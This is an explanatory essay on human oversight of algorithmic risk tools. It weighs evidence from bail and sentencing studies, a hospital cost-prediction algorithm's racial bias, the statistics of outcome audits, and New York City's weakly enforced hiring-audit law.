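Of the defendants whom the judges released, 15.9 per cent committed misconduct, compared with an estimated 14.7 per cent if the judges had released everybody. This suggests that the people they detained were, if anything, safer than average. Releasing everyone would still increase total misconduct, from about 132 people in every 1,000 defendants to about 147, because more people would be free to commit it.

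At its own threshold, the tool's estimated misconduct rate was only slightly lower, by less than a percentage point, than if defendants had been released at random, so much of its advantage over the judges came from the judges doing worse than chance. A more complex machine-learning model using the same facts lowered misconduct by a further 0.4 percentage points, and 95 per cent of judges did worse than that model.

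Angelova and colleagues tested whether the judges with poor results had different priorities, such as preventing violence even if more defendants missed hearings. The results were similar whether they counted only missed hearings, only new arrests or only violent arrests. When they weighted each kind of misconduct by its estimated cost to society, 91 per cent of judges did worse than the tool. They also grouped defendants by race, age, education level and charge, and in each group at least 74 per cent of judges did worse than the tool.

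The judges with poor results also did not seem to be giving up accuracy for racial fairness. Among defendants equally likely to commit misconduct, about a third of all the judges had smaller racial gaps in release than the tool, but the judges who forecast better also tended to be fairer.

The differences between judges persist over time, so luck does not explain them either. The researchers split each judge's cases into an earlier and a later half. Judges predicted from the earlier half to be one point worse than the tool were, on average, 0.69 points worse in the later half. Estimates for individual judges are still generally too imprecise to grade them reliably.

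### What the better judges do differently

Ten per cent of 62 judges is only about six people, so Angelova and colleagues used a wider "high-skill" group to learn what good judges do. It included every judge whose estimated chance of being worse than the tool was below 90 per cent. Some of these judges were probably no better than the tool, but the group's misconduct rate averaged 1.5 points below the tool's. The rate for the remaining, "low-skill" judges averaged 3.5 points above the tool's.

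The two groups overrode the tool about equally often and at similar risk scores. Years of experience, political party and having a law degree made no detectable difference. Former police officers, however, were about 25 percentage points less likely to be in the high-skill group.

*Do Judges Behave Like Algorithms?* (2026) reports that simple decision trees with a few cues can accurately model bail decisions. In this city, though, the facts the tool used explained only about a fifth of the variation in either group's release decisions. The rest of the variation could reflect private information or noise.

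To find out which, the researchers trained one model to imitate each group's decisions, using only the facts available to the tool. The two models performed about equally well, and slightly worse than the tool. The high-skill judges did better than the model that imitated them, which suggests they used private information well. The low-skill judges did worse than their model, so whatever they added to the recorded facts made their decisions worse.

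The researchers could see much of this private information. Judges in this court usually decide from a written report before the hearing, which is held by video and generally lasts less than five minutes. Low-skill judges were much less likely than high-skill judges to release people with an out-of-state address or no telephone number, although these facts do little to predict misconduct. They were more willing to release people charged with violence against an adult and people for whom a pretrial officer had noted an aggravating factor, such as a threat to the community, both of which did predict misconduct. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi call this evidence suggestive because the sample includes only 62 judges.

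Low-skill judges also overreacted to shocking events. After police arrested a released defendant for murder or another serious violent crime, low-skill judges released unrelated defendants 5.6 percentage points less often over the next four shifts, while high-skill judges hardly changed. Across all judges, the drop was 10 points for non-white defendants and close to zero for white ones. The drop was mostly among people with low scores, and misconduct rates did not measurably improve. Release rates were back to normal by the fourth shift. In the election study by Angelova and colleagues, judges' decisions also returned to normal soon after the vote.

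The two groups also set different conditions for release. At the same risk score, high-skill judges were about 10 percentage points less likely to require money bail, 13 points more likely to order supervision and 9 points more likely to impose drug or alcohol conditions. In a survey of 28 of the judges, the high-skill ones reported giving less weight to race and more to mental health, substance abuse and financial resources when setting money bail.

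These conditions make the results harder to interpret. When a judge sets money bail, release depends partly on who can pay, so a low-skill judge's released defendants may be a poor selection even if the judge did not forecast badly. If supervision or treatment prevents misconduct, some of the high-skill judges' success came from how they managed people after release. The measure records only whether a defendant was released or detained, so it cannot separate good management from good forecasting.

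### The Dane County trial

In Dane County, Wisconsin, a court commissioner decides whether an arrested person can leave on a signature bond, which requires no deposit, or must post cash bail. From mid-2017 to the end of 2019, researchers showed the commissioner the Public Safety Assessment in a randomly chosen half of hearings. *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2025) analysed 1,891 first arrests from this trial.

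They counted two kinds of mistake. One is a signature bond for somebody whom the police then rearrest. The other is unnecessary cash bail, meaning cash bail for somebody who would not have been rearrested on a signature bond. Nobody can identify individual cases of the second kind, but their frequency with and without the scores can be compared because random assignment should give both halves of the trial about the same share of people who would not be rearrested on a signature bond. Suppose commissioners without the scores give signature bonds to 600 such people in every 1,000 cases, and commissioners with the scores give them to 580. Then the scores have led to 20 more unnecessary cash bails per 1,000 cases.

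Commissioners who saw the recommendation agreed with it 5.6 percentage points more often, but neither kind of mistake changed significantly.

The trial had no group in which the tool decided alone, so Ben-Michael and colleagues calculated the best and worst results it could have had. Even in the best case, the tool would have led to substantially more unnecessary cash bail than the judges' decisions did. They found no clear difference in missed rearrests.

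Which system is better depends on how bad each kind of mistake is. If one unnecessary cash bail is at least 1.78 times as bad as one missed rearrest, the human decisions are better. Below that ratio, the data do not show which system is better. They do not show the tool to be better at any ratio between 0.01 and 100.

These interim data cover about 40 per cent of the trial's cases. Ben-Michael and colleagues present the results as an illustration of their method, not as the trial's final findings.

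The full trial, however, supports the finding that the scores did not help. Griffin, Danser and colleagues (2024), in *Randomized Control Trial Evaluation of the Implementation of the PSA-DMF*, reported that 28 per cent of defendants had a new offence on their record when commissioners could see the scores, and 27 per cent when they could not. They also found no significant change in missed hearings, time in jail or racial fairness. The result about the tool deciding alone rests only on the interim data.

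Cash bail is also a rough measure of who stays in jail, because some people pay and leave, while others stay in custody even though they owe no bail. *Triage Score* (2026), which uses a newer trial in Utah to evaluate and improve the same tool, gives defendants whom immigration authorities want to deport as an example of the second group.

### A harsh threshold or a poor ranking?

The tool did better than most judges in the mid-Atlantic city, but in Dane County it required more unnecessary cash bail than the commissioners did. The two studies cover different tools and decisions, and they differ in whether they hold the release or bail rate fixed.

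| | Mid-Atlantic city | Dane County |
|---|---|---|
| Decision | Release or detain | Signature bond or cash bail |
| Cases | 37,855 | 1,891 |
| Source of randomness | Which judge gets the case | Whether the commissioner sees the score |
| When human and tool disagree | Either may be harsher | The tool is usually harsher |
| Comparison with the tool alone | At each judge's own release rate | At the tool's own threshold |
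| Finding | 90% of judges do worse | The tool requires more unnecessary cash bail |

Ben-Michael and colleagues compared the commissioners with the tool at its own threshold, and the tool recommended cash bail more often than commissioners imposed it. A tool that demands cash bail from more people will usually demand it unnecessarily from more people, even if it ranks them well. An invented example with 1,000 people, 250 of whom would be rearrested on a signature bond, shows how this could happen:

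| | Cash bail | Unnecessary cash bail | Missed rearrests | Total mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Commissioner | 200 | 120 | 170 | 290 |
| Tool at its own threshold | 350 | 215 | 115 | 330 |
| Tool at the commissioner's bail rate | 200 | 110 | 160 | 270 |

The tool in this example ranks people better than the commissioner does, but it makes more mistakes because someone set its threshold too harshly. With a more lenient threshold, it would make fewer mistakes than the commissioner.

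People also set the real tool's threshold. A separate formula, the decision-making framework, turns the Public Safety Assessment's scores into a recommendation on cash bail. *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (2024), an earlier draft of the paper, lists a county's resources and its tolerance of misbehaviour among the formula's inputs. A county that tolerated more misbehaviour could have had a more lenient tool with the same scores.

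So a harsh threshold may explain the tool's poor result in Dane County, but Ben-Michael and colleagues did not test this interpretation. If the threshold fully explained the result, the tool should also have missed fewer rearrests, but the data are too imprecise to show whether it would have.

There is also evidence that the tool ranked people poorly. Griffin and colleagues found that people with high scores for missing court missed it only slightly more often than people with low scores. They consider this weak ranking one of the two most likely reasons that showing the scores changed no outcomes. The other is that bail itself made little difference, since they estimate that only about 5 per cent of people would behave better because of it.

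Ben-Michael and colleagues' method can evaluate any rule for deciding cases, including one that matches the commissioners' bail rate, so researchers could use it on the full trial data to test the threshold explanation.

### How a score can change priorities

The comparisons so far treat each judge's preferred threshold as fixed, but seeing a score may change how cautious a judge wants to be. Green and Chen tested this in *Algorithmic Risk Assessments Can Alter Human Decision-Making Processes in High-Stakes Government Contexts* (2021), an online experiment with 2,140 Americans who were not recruited as experts. About half considered bail cases, and the rest considered applications for government home improvement loans.

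If people shown a risk score detain more defendants, they may think the defendants are riskier or give the same risk more weight. To tell these apart, Green and Chen needed to know how risky each defendant seemed to the participants. Asking participants to estimate risk just before deciding would have made even those without a score think about risk. So Green and Chen asked some participants only for estimates and others only for decisions, and showed the score to some people in each group. They used the average estimate for each defendant as a proxy for the risk perceived by the people making decisions.

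The score made estimates more accurate in both settings. It also made perceived risk matter more to detention decisions. Each additional ten percentage points of perceived risk multiplied the odds of detention by 1.82 without the score and by 2.39 with it. The score made a defendant with a perceived risk of 30 per cent 6.3 percentage points less likely to be detained, and one with a perceived risk of 60 per cent 8.7 percentage points more likely.

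Green and Chen used simulations to separate this shift in priorities from the change in risk estimates. In the simulations, the shift reduced detention by 4.9 points for white defendants and 3.0 points for Black defendants, which widened the racial gap from 5.6 to 7.5 points.

In the loan cases, the score lowered the average perceived risk of default from 38.5 to 24.3 per cent. That change alone should have reduced rejections from about 22 to 15 per cent, but they were about 23 per cent because participants shown a score were more cautious at every level of perceived risk. This extra caution offset the increase in loans to low-income applicants that better forecasts could have produced.

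The loan result is probably the stronger evidence. In the bail cases, Green and Chen used the average of other people's risk estimates. A score may make people agree more about each defendant, which would make decisions follow that average more closely even if nobody gave risk more weight. Green and Chen did rule out a related explanation, that the score made participants more confident. Greater agreement would not easily explain why participants rejected more loan applicants at the same level of perceived risk.

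Real courts show effects related to those in Green and Chen's online experiment, whose participants were laypeople rather than judges. In Dane County, among people who scored 5 out of 6 for new criminal activity, 58 per cent got signature bonds when commissioners could not see the tool and 45 per cent did when they could. Bails of $500 or less accounted for most of the difference. Albright found that Kentucky's judges became more lenient when the law recommended leniency. Neither result shows whether officials changed their estimates of risk or their priorities, which Green and Chen designed their experiment to separate.

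Angelova and colleagues' measure would miss a change like this. If seeing the tool made a judge detain twice as many people, the measure would compare that judge with the tool at the new, lower release rate, and the result could still be zero. Asking judges might not reveal the change either. Compared with participants who had not seen a score, those in Green and Chen's experiment who had seen one gave risk more weight in their decisions but afterwards expressed less support for basing decisions on risk.

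## Whether the evidence against overrides reaches system-level control

Most judges in the mid-Atlantic city forecast misconduct worse than their tool did, and probation officers who changed risk levels usually made them less accurate. These studies measured people's forecasts against an outcome that other people had already chosen. They did not test how well people choose outcomes, so they don't show that people should have less control over algorithms in general. They also don't show that legislators and managers choose well, because their subjects were judges and officers.

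### From bad overrides to no human oversight

Written out in full, the argument against human oversight has five steps:

1. When people override an algorithm in individual cases, they usually make its forecasts less accurate.
2. People should not have a power that they use to make forecasts less accurate.
3. So people should not be able to override an algorithm in individual cases.
4. Choosing an algorithm's objective and threshold, and deciding whether to use it, are powers of the same kind.
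5. So people should not have those powers either.

Step 1 fits the evidence from bail and corrections better than the evidence from child welfare. Step 2 is a value judgement, and anyone who believes in a right to individual consideration will reject it. Even if both are true, the argument fails at step 4.

The bail study counted missed court dates and new arrests because the law there directs judges to prevent them. Angelova and colleagues state that their method suits settings where the decision-makers' objective is "both known and well measured". If the law had also directed judges to protect defendants' jobs, the same decisions could have scored better or worse. An accuracy figure measures how well someone predicted a particular outcome, so people have to choose that outcome first. The figure can't show whether they chose the right outcome or who should have chosen it.

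Angelova and colleagues held each judge's release rate fixed, so their results also don't show where a court should set the threshold, such as whether it should release 70 or 95 per cent of defendants.

The study bears on the deployment decision because it gives a legislature a reason to make judges follow the tool more often. But a legislature that acted on it would be exercising system-level control, so even carrying out step 3 requires someone with authority over the whole system.

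Step 5 also cannot be carried out literally. Ludwig and Mullainathan explain in *Fragile Algorithms and Fallible Decision-Makers* (2021) that a machine-learning program needs an exact objective, including how much each kind of wrong prediction matters. A government could let a second algorithm choose the objective, but then somebody would have to define a good choice for that algorithm. Taking the choice of objective away from legislators and managers would mostly give it to software developers. In criminal justice, according to Ludwig and Mullainathan, developers already sometimes set the risk thresholds alone.

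Green is strongly sceptical of overrides, but he too writes that the right response is not simply to abandon human oversight and leave governments dependent on algorithms.

A weaker version of step 4 is more plausible. Officials' choices often depend on forecasts, and officials may forecast as badly as judges do. A legislator who raises a threshold expects some number of extra missed hearings. There is good reason to distrust her own guess at that number, but she can ask analysts to estimate it. When New York City replaced its pretrial tool in 2019, it set the new threshold using estimates of how many more people could go home without raising the rate of missed court dates. Officials still had to decide that the existing rate was acceptable, because forecasts could not determine that.

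### Do officials make the same mistakes?

A study of judges can't show that legislators, managers or auditors are any better, so bad overrides aren't evidence in favour of system-level control. But such a study can suggest why decisions in single cases go wrong, and some of those causes also affect people who control whole systems.

| Cause of bad overrides | Does it affect people who control the system? | Evidence about them |
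|---|---|---|
| Inconsistent weighting | Much less, though they can choose weights that are consistently wrong | Fairly good |
| Overreaction to shocking events | Yes, and the effects can last longer | Mixed |
| Uneven blame for visible mistakes | Probably, but some of them escape blame altogether | A few cases |
| Poor feedback | Less, if somebody audits outcomes and acts on the results | Several cases of slow or missing action |

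Judges weigh the same facts differently from one another, and from one day to the next. Ludwig and Mullainathan report that in New York City the most lenient fifth of judges released nearly 25 percentage points more defendants than the strictest fifth. They also cite a study that found judges in Louisiana gave sentences about 6 per cent longer after the state university's football team unexpectedly lost. A checklist always gives two people with the same answers the same points.

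The drawback is that a bad weight on a checklist applies to everybody. A defendant from out of state has a fair chance of avoiding a judge who is too suspicious of such defendants, but a checklist that gives too many points for an out-of-state address puts all of them at a disadvantage. However, officials can test the weights on past cases before anyone uses them.

Shocking events probably affect legislators as well as the bail judges, who became harsher after a released defendant's arrest for a serious violent crime. In *The Impact of Mass Shootings on Gun Policy* (2020), Michael Luca, Deepak Malhotra and Christopher Poliquin found that American state legislatures introduced about 15 per cent more gun bills in the year after a mass shooting in the state, although such shootings account for a small share of gun deaths. Other research on responses to mass shootings has had mixed results, and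 most bills never become law. A legislature also takes longer to act than a bail judge, which gives people time to calm down. But a law passed in a panic stays in force until somebody changes it, whereas the judges' release rates recovered within days.

Legislators who set thresholds face much the same imbalance of blame as judges, because needless detentions are rarely discovered. If Albright was right that Kentucky's judges could share the blame with the legislature, then legislators took on some of it.

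Managers and vendors may have the opposite problem. If they can push the blame for a faulty algorithm onto front-line staff, as Green argues, they have too little reason to check whether it works. Researchers have measured how judges behave before elections, but the evidence about managers is thin. It comes from cases such as the facial recognition arrest in Detroit, which don't show how often the problem occurs.

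System-level control has its clearest potential advantage in feedback. Bail judges rarely learn how their decisions turned out. According to Angelova and colleagues, a released defendant who is arrested again generally goes before a different judge. They suggest regularly giving judges information about released defendants who went on to commit misconduct. I would add those who did not, since otherwise judges would hear only about the releases that went wrong.

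An audit can combine thousands of outcomes that no single judge would see, but it helps only if somebody carries it out and somebody else acts on the results. New York City used its previous pretrial tool from 2003 to 2019, although it showed signs of miscalibration by race. In 2021 Ludwig and Mullainathan complained that agencies often could not tell whether a vendor's algorithm worked. No American rule required algorithms to pass trials before use, as new medicines must.

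New York has since tried to require more checks, with limited success. Its Local Law 144, which took effect in July 2023, makes employers who use certain hiring algorithms publish audits for race and gender bias. *Null Compliance* (2024) calls it the first law of its kind in the world. But NYSSCPA (2024), the state's society of accountants, reported that Cornell University researchers had found disclosures from only 18 of 391 companies. Some of the other 373 may not use software the law covers, but a job applicant can't tell from a missing report whether the law applies.

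McDonough (2026) reported in *State audit finds room for improvement in NYC's AI governance* that the city had also only partly implemented 2023 recommendations about its own use of AI.

When officials do act, they can change many decisions at once. New York's old pretrial tool recommended release for 32 per cent of Black defendants and 41 per cent of white defendants. A new tool and threshold raised those figures to 83.9 and 83.5 per cent. Judges then reintroduced a gap of about 3 percentage points in favour of white defendants. Ludwig and Mullainathan's research centre helped to build the new tool, so they are not neutral judges of it. They also argue more broadly that biased algorithms are easier to fix than biased people. Researchers have documented racial bias in how employers read CVs for two decades, and little has changed.

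### A hospital algorithm that predicted the wrong thing

The best-documented case of officials choosing a bad objective comes from American healthcare. Hospitals run programmes that give patients with complex needs extra help, such as dedicated nurses and additional appointments. Because these programmes are expensive, hospitals use algorithms to decide which patients to offer them to. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) studied one widely used algorithm at a large academic hospital, with data on 6,079 Black and 43,539 white patients.

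The hospital automatically identified patients for the programme if their scores were in the top 3 per cent. It referred those above the 55th percentile to their doctors, who could look at their records and consider enrolling them. The algorithm did not use race. It was meant to find people with complex health needs, but it predicted how much their care would cost in the following year.

Sicker people generally use more care, so cost partly reflects need. But the hospital's Black patients generated about $1,800 a year less in costs than white patients with the same number of chronic illnesses. Obermeyer and colleagues suggest that poverty, discrimination and distrust of doctors may contribute. An algorithm that predicted cost accurately therefore underestimated how ill Black patients were. At the score where automatic identification began, Black patients had an average of 4.8 chronic conditions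 and white patients 3.8.

To estimate the effect, the researchers simulated replacing healthier white patients above that score with sicker Black patients below it, until the patients at the margin were equally ill. The share of Black patients in the automatically identified group rose from 17.7 to 46.5 per cent.

The algorithm would have passed an audit that checked only its own objective, predicting cost. At the median score, Black patients went on to cost $5,147 and white patients $4,995, which is nearly equal. Many people in the industry were checking cost predictions too. When the Society of Actuaries compared ten leading algorithms, including this one, it measured accuracy by how well they predicted cost. The developers therefore had plenty of feedback about cost, but cost was the wrong outcome to check.

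Obermeyer and colleagues also trained three new algorithms on the same kind of data, each to predict a different outcome. They then looked at the 3 per cent of patients whom each one ranked highest:

| Outcome predicted | Share of all costs in this group | Share of all active chronic conditions | Black patients in the group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 16.5% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Avoidable cost (emergencies and hospital stays) | 14.2% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
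| Active chronic conditions | 12.1% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

Of the three algorithms, the one trained on total cost is the most accurate at finding expensive patients and the least accurate at finding chronically ill ones. A hospital has to decide which patients it wants to find before it can say which algorithm is best, which is why step 4 of the argument against human oversight fails.

Doctors had a chance to correct the bias, since they could enrol a patient whose score understated their illness. The researchers compared the doctors' choices with simulated ones that kept the enrolment rate at each score the same:

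| How patients enter the programme | Black patients enrolled | Share of all active chronic conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Doctors' actual choices | 19.2% | 3.3% |
| At random among patients with similar scores | 18.3% | 3.4% |
| Sickest patients among those with similar scores | 26.9% | 6.4% |

The share of Black patients among those the doctors chose did not differ by a statistically significant amount from the share that random selection would have produced. This doesn't prove that the doctors chose badly. Enrolment also depended on things like where a patient lived and whether their insurance had continued, and a doctor might have preferred patients who would benefit more over sicker ones. But the doctors' discretion left most of the bias in place. A doctor who sees one patient at a time also has little chance of noticing that Black patients with a given score have, on average, one more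 chronic condition than white patients with the same score.

The researchers then contacted the manufacturer, which repeated the analysis on its own national data for about 3.7 million patients. At the same scores, Black patients had a total of 48,772 more active chronic conditions than white patients. The researchers and the manufacturer tried changing only the outcome the algorithm predicted, from cost to an index that combined cost and health, and the excess fell by 84 per cent to 7,758.

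Supporters and critics of system-level control can both cite this case. Critics can point out that people at the manufacturer and across the industry chose a bad objective, and that algorithms of this type score about 200 million Americans a year by industry estimates, a scale no single doctor's mistake could reach. Supporters can point out that people also found the mistake and largely corrected it in the data, which the doctors' case-by-case choices had not done.

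However, the researchers who did the audit could see the algorithm's inputs, its objective and the patients' later health, which outsiders rarely can. They also had to decide for themselves that health mattered more than cost. The 84 per cent reduction comes from a test on existing data, so it doesn't show that any patient received better care.

Ludwig and Mullainathan (Mullainathan worked on both studies) call the underlying error omitted payoff bias. It arises when an algorithm's objective leaves out something the decision-maker cares about. They think it is a particular danger in sentencing, where judges also consider remorse and blame, and less of one in bail, where the law limits the decision to risk. A judge who overrides a sentencing tool may therefore be considering something its builders left out, and a study that measures only reoffending would count the override as an error.

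### Writing exceptions into the rules

Some arrangements fall between the two kinds of control. For example, officials can write a general rule for exceptions that changes the algorithm's recommendation whenever certain facts are present. This is system-level control, since the officials decide no individual case, but it addresses the same problem that overrides are meant to solve.

Green distinguishes rules, which have clear definitions and consequences, from standards, which leave room for discretion. "Ignore a missed hearing if hospital records show that the defendant was a patient that day" is a rule. Slobogin's test of extremely persuasive evidence is a standard, because each judge has to decide what counts as extremely persuasive.

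Officials can test a rule before they adopt it. Suppose a proposed exception would have applied to 200 past cases, and the algorithm's yes-or-no forecast was wrong in 130 of them. Reversing all 200 forecasts would have made 130 right instead of 70, so the exception would have helped. If the algorithm had been wrong in only 60, the exception would have done harm. Nobody can run this test on a judge's general feel for a case, because that feel doesn't specify which past cases it would have changed. The test also needs outcomes for the past cases, which courts lack for defendants who stayed in jail.

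The hospital study simulates choosing the sickest patients among those with similar scores. This is a rule-based exception because it keeps the cost algorithm but adds a criterion that the algorithm neglects. Fixing the objective itself, by enrolling the patients with the worst predicted health whatever their original score, would have done slightly more, raising the share of Black patients from 26.9 to 29.2 per cent.

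But a written exception can be worse than discretion. The American federal probation service's policy on sex offences produced much less accurate risk levels than officers' own judgement did. The service could have discovered this in advance by applying the policy to old cases.

Rules for exceptions can also move discretion somewhere less visible. American legislatures introduced sentencing guidelines in the 1970s partly because judges were so inconsistent. Ludwig and Mullainathan note that the guidelines may have shifted discretion to prosecutors, who decide which crimes to charge and which plea bargains to offer. An exception for defendants with a verified job would give power to whoever verifies the job. Some pretrial officers Riley interviewed already shaped the answers that went into a score.

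Overrides can lead to new rules if staff record their reasons. An agency could test the most common reasons on past cases and add those that pass to the algorithm or its list of exceptions. Substance abuse, the reason federal probation officers gave most often, might well fail because their tool already counts it. A one-way ticket abroad is too rare to test this way, so officials would still have to decide whether a judge who learns of one may act on it.

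## What audits of aggregate outcomes can and cannot detect

There are too few past cases to test an exception for one-way tickets abroad, and the same shortage limits audits of whole systems. An auditor can show that a tool ranks people badly or treats two groups differently only if enough cases have recorded outcomes.

### What an audit computes

An auditor of a pretrial tool usually starts by calculating the share of released defendants with each score who missed court or were arrested again. If that share rises steadily with the score, the tool ranks people sensibly. In Dane County, the share who missed hearings barely rose with the score.

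Error rates by group come next. The false positive rate is the share of people who stayed out of trouble but whom the tool had rated high risk. The false negative rate is the share of people who committed misconduct but whom the tool had rated low risk. A tool can do equally well for two groups on outcome rates and still give them very different error rates. An invented example with 1,000 released people in each group shows how:

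| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Rated high risk | 500 | 200 |
| Misconduct among those rated high | 200 of 500 (40%) | 80 of 200 (40%) |
| Misconduct among those rated low | 50 of 500 (10%) | 80 of 800 (10%) |
| False positive rate | 300 of 750 (40%) | 120 of 840 (14%) |
| False negative rate | 50 of 250 (20%) | 80 of 160 (50%) |

A high rating means a 40 per cent chance of misconduct in both groups. But among people who did not commit misconduct, the tool was nearly three times as likely to rate a member of group A high risk as a member of group B. More data would not resolve this, because an imperfect tool cannot pass both tests when the groups differ in their overall rate of misconduct (here 25 and 16 per cent). Somebody has to decide which test matters more.

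Auditors also repeat these calculations to look for change over time. A checklist fitted to old records may predict less well after the police change whom they arrest. Software can change faster than arrest practices. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes independent audits of the leading AI developers and warns that a finding about an AI system may become misleading within days or weeks. It also proposes that findings expire automatically when their assumptions no longer hold.

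None of these measures tests whether the outcome was well chosen, so the hospital algorithm that predicted cost could have passed an audit while understating how ill Black patients were.

### How many cases it takes

The average gap between judges and the tool in the mid-Atlantic city was 2.4 percentage points, which Angelova and colleagues describe as a 15 per cent rise in misconduct. Suppose an auditor wants to tell a group with a true misconduct rate of 16 per cent from one with a rate of 18.4 per cent. The auditor accepts a 5 per cent risk of a false alarm and wants an 80 per cent chance of detecting the gap. Those two choices produce the constant 7.85 in the usual formula:

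people per group ≈ 7.85 × (0.16 × 0.84 + 0.184 × 0.816) ÷ 0.024² ≈ 3,900

Because the formula squares the gap, a gap half as large needs about 15,000 people per group.

The average judge in that city released about 500 defendants in three and a half years. At that pace, an auditor would need more than 25 years of records to compare two judges reliably.

Audits of aggregate outcomes can also miss rare faults. A fault that affects one case in 1,000 changes the overall error rate by only a tenth of a percentage point. An auditor who samples cases at random has to draw about 3,000 for a 95 per cent chance of including even one affected case, since the chance of including none is 0.999^3,000, or about 5 per cent. Even then, the auditor can recognise the wrong score only by comparing the file with the original records.

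### Outcomes that a strict rule would hide

Larger samples don't help if the outcomes are missing. If Kentucky had made its old checklist binding, courts would have detained everyone who scored 14 or more. Auditors could still have discovered that the threshold was too lenient, because misconduct by people scoring 12 or 13 would have appeared in the records. But they could not have discovered that it was too harsh, because the audit would have looked the same even if the checklist had been wrong about everyone detained.

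Judges currently supply much of the missing data by releasing some people whom the tool would detain. If every judge in the mid-Atlantic city had followed the tool, all 62 would have had almost the same release rate, and Angelova and colleagues could not have used the differences between them to estimate the missing outcomes. The best evidence against judges' overrides therefore depends on those overrides. A city that abolished overrides because of this evidence could not repeat the study ten years later to check whether the tool still worked.

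A court could collect the data with less misconduct by releasing a few people above the threshold at random. Suppose a court has 10,000 defendants a year and a tool recommends detaining 1,600 of them, 20 per cent of whom would commit misconduct if released. Releasing one in 20 of the 1,600 at random would free 80 people, about 16 of whom would commit misconduct. After a year, an auditor would know the misconduct rate among everyone the tool recommends detaining to within about nine percentage points either way, and after four years to within about four. By comparison, the judges' overrides in the mid-Atlantic city added about 200 people with misconduct per 10,000 defendants. The court would not need to detain anyone at random, because auditors already see what happens to the people it releases.

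Many people would still object to a lottery for release. It would free some defendants whom the court considers dangerous, and for each one it freed, it would leave in jail 19 others who had an equally good claim to release. A court could restrict the lottery to defendants who score just above the threshold, where the decision is closest, but it would then learn nothing about those with the highest scores.

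### What override logs add

Auditors can also use overrides to choose which cases to examine. The fault in the earlier example affects one case in 1,000, or about ten in 10,000. If staff override 500 of the 10,000 cases for all sorts of reasons and catch half of the faulty ones, the override log contains five faulty cases, or one in 100. An auditor who reads about 300 overrides then has the same 95 per cent chance of finding a faulty case as an auditor who reads 3,000 random files.

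When Allegheny County's child welfare tool was faulty, researchers measured the call screeners' corrections only after recalculating the scores. But an analyst who had simply read the low-scoring calls that screeners chose to investigate would probably have noticed families with long histories that the scores ignored.

A log contains only the faults that staff noticed, and the reasons they record may be too brief to help. For example, a judge could have satisfied Kentucky's law by giving "flight risk" as the reason, but an auditor couldn't tell from that what the judge saw.

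An audit of one agency's log may also miss faults that arise between agencies. For *Data Patching*, Rahman, Ahmed and Sultana (2026) interviewed 41 people in Bangladesh who had struggled to use records from one institution at another. Often both institutions had followed their own rules, so separate audits could have cleared both while people still went without a service.

### New York's hiring audits

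New York City's Local Law 144 requires employers that use certain hiring or promotion software to commission an independent audit every year, publish a summary and notify applicants. The auditor calculates the share of each sex and racial group that the software selects, then divides it by the share for the most selected group to get an impact ratio. If the software advances 50 of 100 men and 40 of 100 women, the women's impact ratio is 0.8. American federal agencies generally treat a ratio below 0.8 as evidence of adverse impact, a rule of thumb known as the four-fifths rule, but the city's law sets no minimum. The audit does not measure how people perform once hired, so it cannot show whether the software chooses good workers.

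For the Cornell study *Null Compliance*, 155 students searched the web pages of 391 employers in autumn 2023, spending up to half an hour on each employer. They found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to applicants. Of the 26 employers that answered follow-up questions, 23 said the law did not apply to them.

They may have been right. The city's rules cover software only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives that output more weight than any other factor, or uses it to overrule other conclusions, including a person's. If two employers use identical software, the one that says its managers give more weight to another factor needs no audit. An employer can therefore avoid a system-level audit by claiming case-by-case discretion, and outsiders can't check the claim.

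Employers also have reasons to hide bad results. Several auditors told researchers that clients had paid for an audit and then declined to publish it. A published audit could help somebody sue for discrimination, and a lawsuit could cost far more than the city's fines, which *Null Compliance* puts at no more than $547,500 a year. Only nine of the 386 impact ratios in the published reports were below 0.8, although auditors said that many hiring tools, perhaps most, have ratios below that level.

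For *Auditing the Audits* (2025), Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues examined all 116 audits they could find by November 2024. In this larger collection, 53 per cent had at least one ratio below 0.8. That is compatible with the Cornell figure, since a single report can contain dozens of ratios.

Missing data made even the good results doubtful. In 83 per cent of the audits, the race or sex of some applicants was unknown. Suppose another 50 people in the earlier example had left their sex blank. If all 50 were women and the software rejected them, it would have advanced 40 of 150 women, for an impact ratio of 0.53. If it advanced them all, the ratio would be 1.2. Gerchick and colleagues calculated similar limits for the audits that gave the number of such applicants, and found that 70 per cent of the ratios could have been below 0.8. That figure rests on an extreme assumption. When they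 assumed instead that these applicants had the same mix of race and sex as the others, it was 28 per cent.

Some audits had little to do with real hiring. The law lets auditors use "test data" when an employer has too few past decisions, and at least one audit used randomly generated applicant scores. Employers may also pool their data, so a company can publish an audit that covers few or none of its own decisions.

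Even with complete data, a fixed cut-off such as 0.8 can mislead auditors. Ferrara (2026), in *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness*, warns that such cut-offs cause false alarms in small groups and miss real differences in large ones. If software advances half of all applicants whatever their race, the ratio for a group of ten will fall below 0.8 by chance about one time in six. With 10,000 applicants in each of two groups, selection rates of 50 and 42 per cent give a ratio of 0.84, which passes even though the software advanced 800 fewer people from one group, a difference chance could not plausibly explain. Ferrara would use statistical tests that adapt to the size of the group and report the smallest difference they could detect. The city's rules instead let auditors leave out any group with less than 2 per cent of the data, which often removes Native American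 and Pacific Islander applicants.

### The agency that checks the audits

New York's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection enforces the law. Its commissioner at the time told the city council that the agency was "not a subject matter expert in artificial intelligence or discrimination issues" (Mayuga 2025, *Testimony of Commissioner Vilda Vera Mayuga*). The agency had received few complaints, and no new resources to make up for its lack of expertise.

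In December 2025, the New York State Comptroller, whose office audits public bodies, called the agency's first two years of enforcement "ineffective", according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). The agency had examined the published audits of 32 companies and found one problem, but the Comptroller's staff found at least 17 possible violations among the same companies. The agency had neither followed its own enforcement workbook nor consulted the city's technology office about possible violations.

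The lack of complaints was poor evidence that employers were complying. The Comptroller's staff made test calls to the city's helpline, and 75 per cent never reached the agency. Timko and Schmidt report in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*, published by a consultancy that sells these audits, that the helpline told one caller to complain to the employer accused of breaking the law. A better helpline would solve only part of the problem, because an applicant sees only their own rejection and cannot tell how the software treated everyone else.

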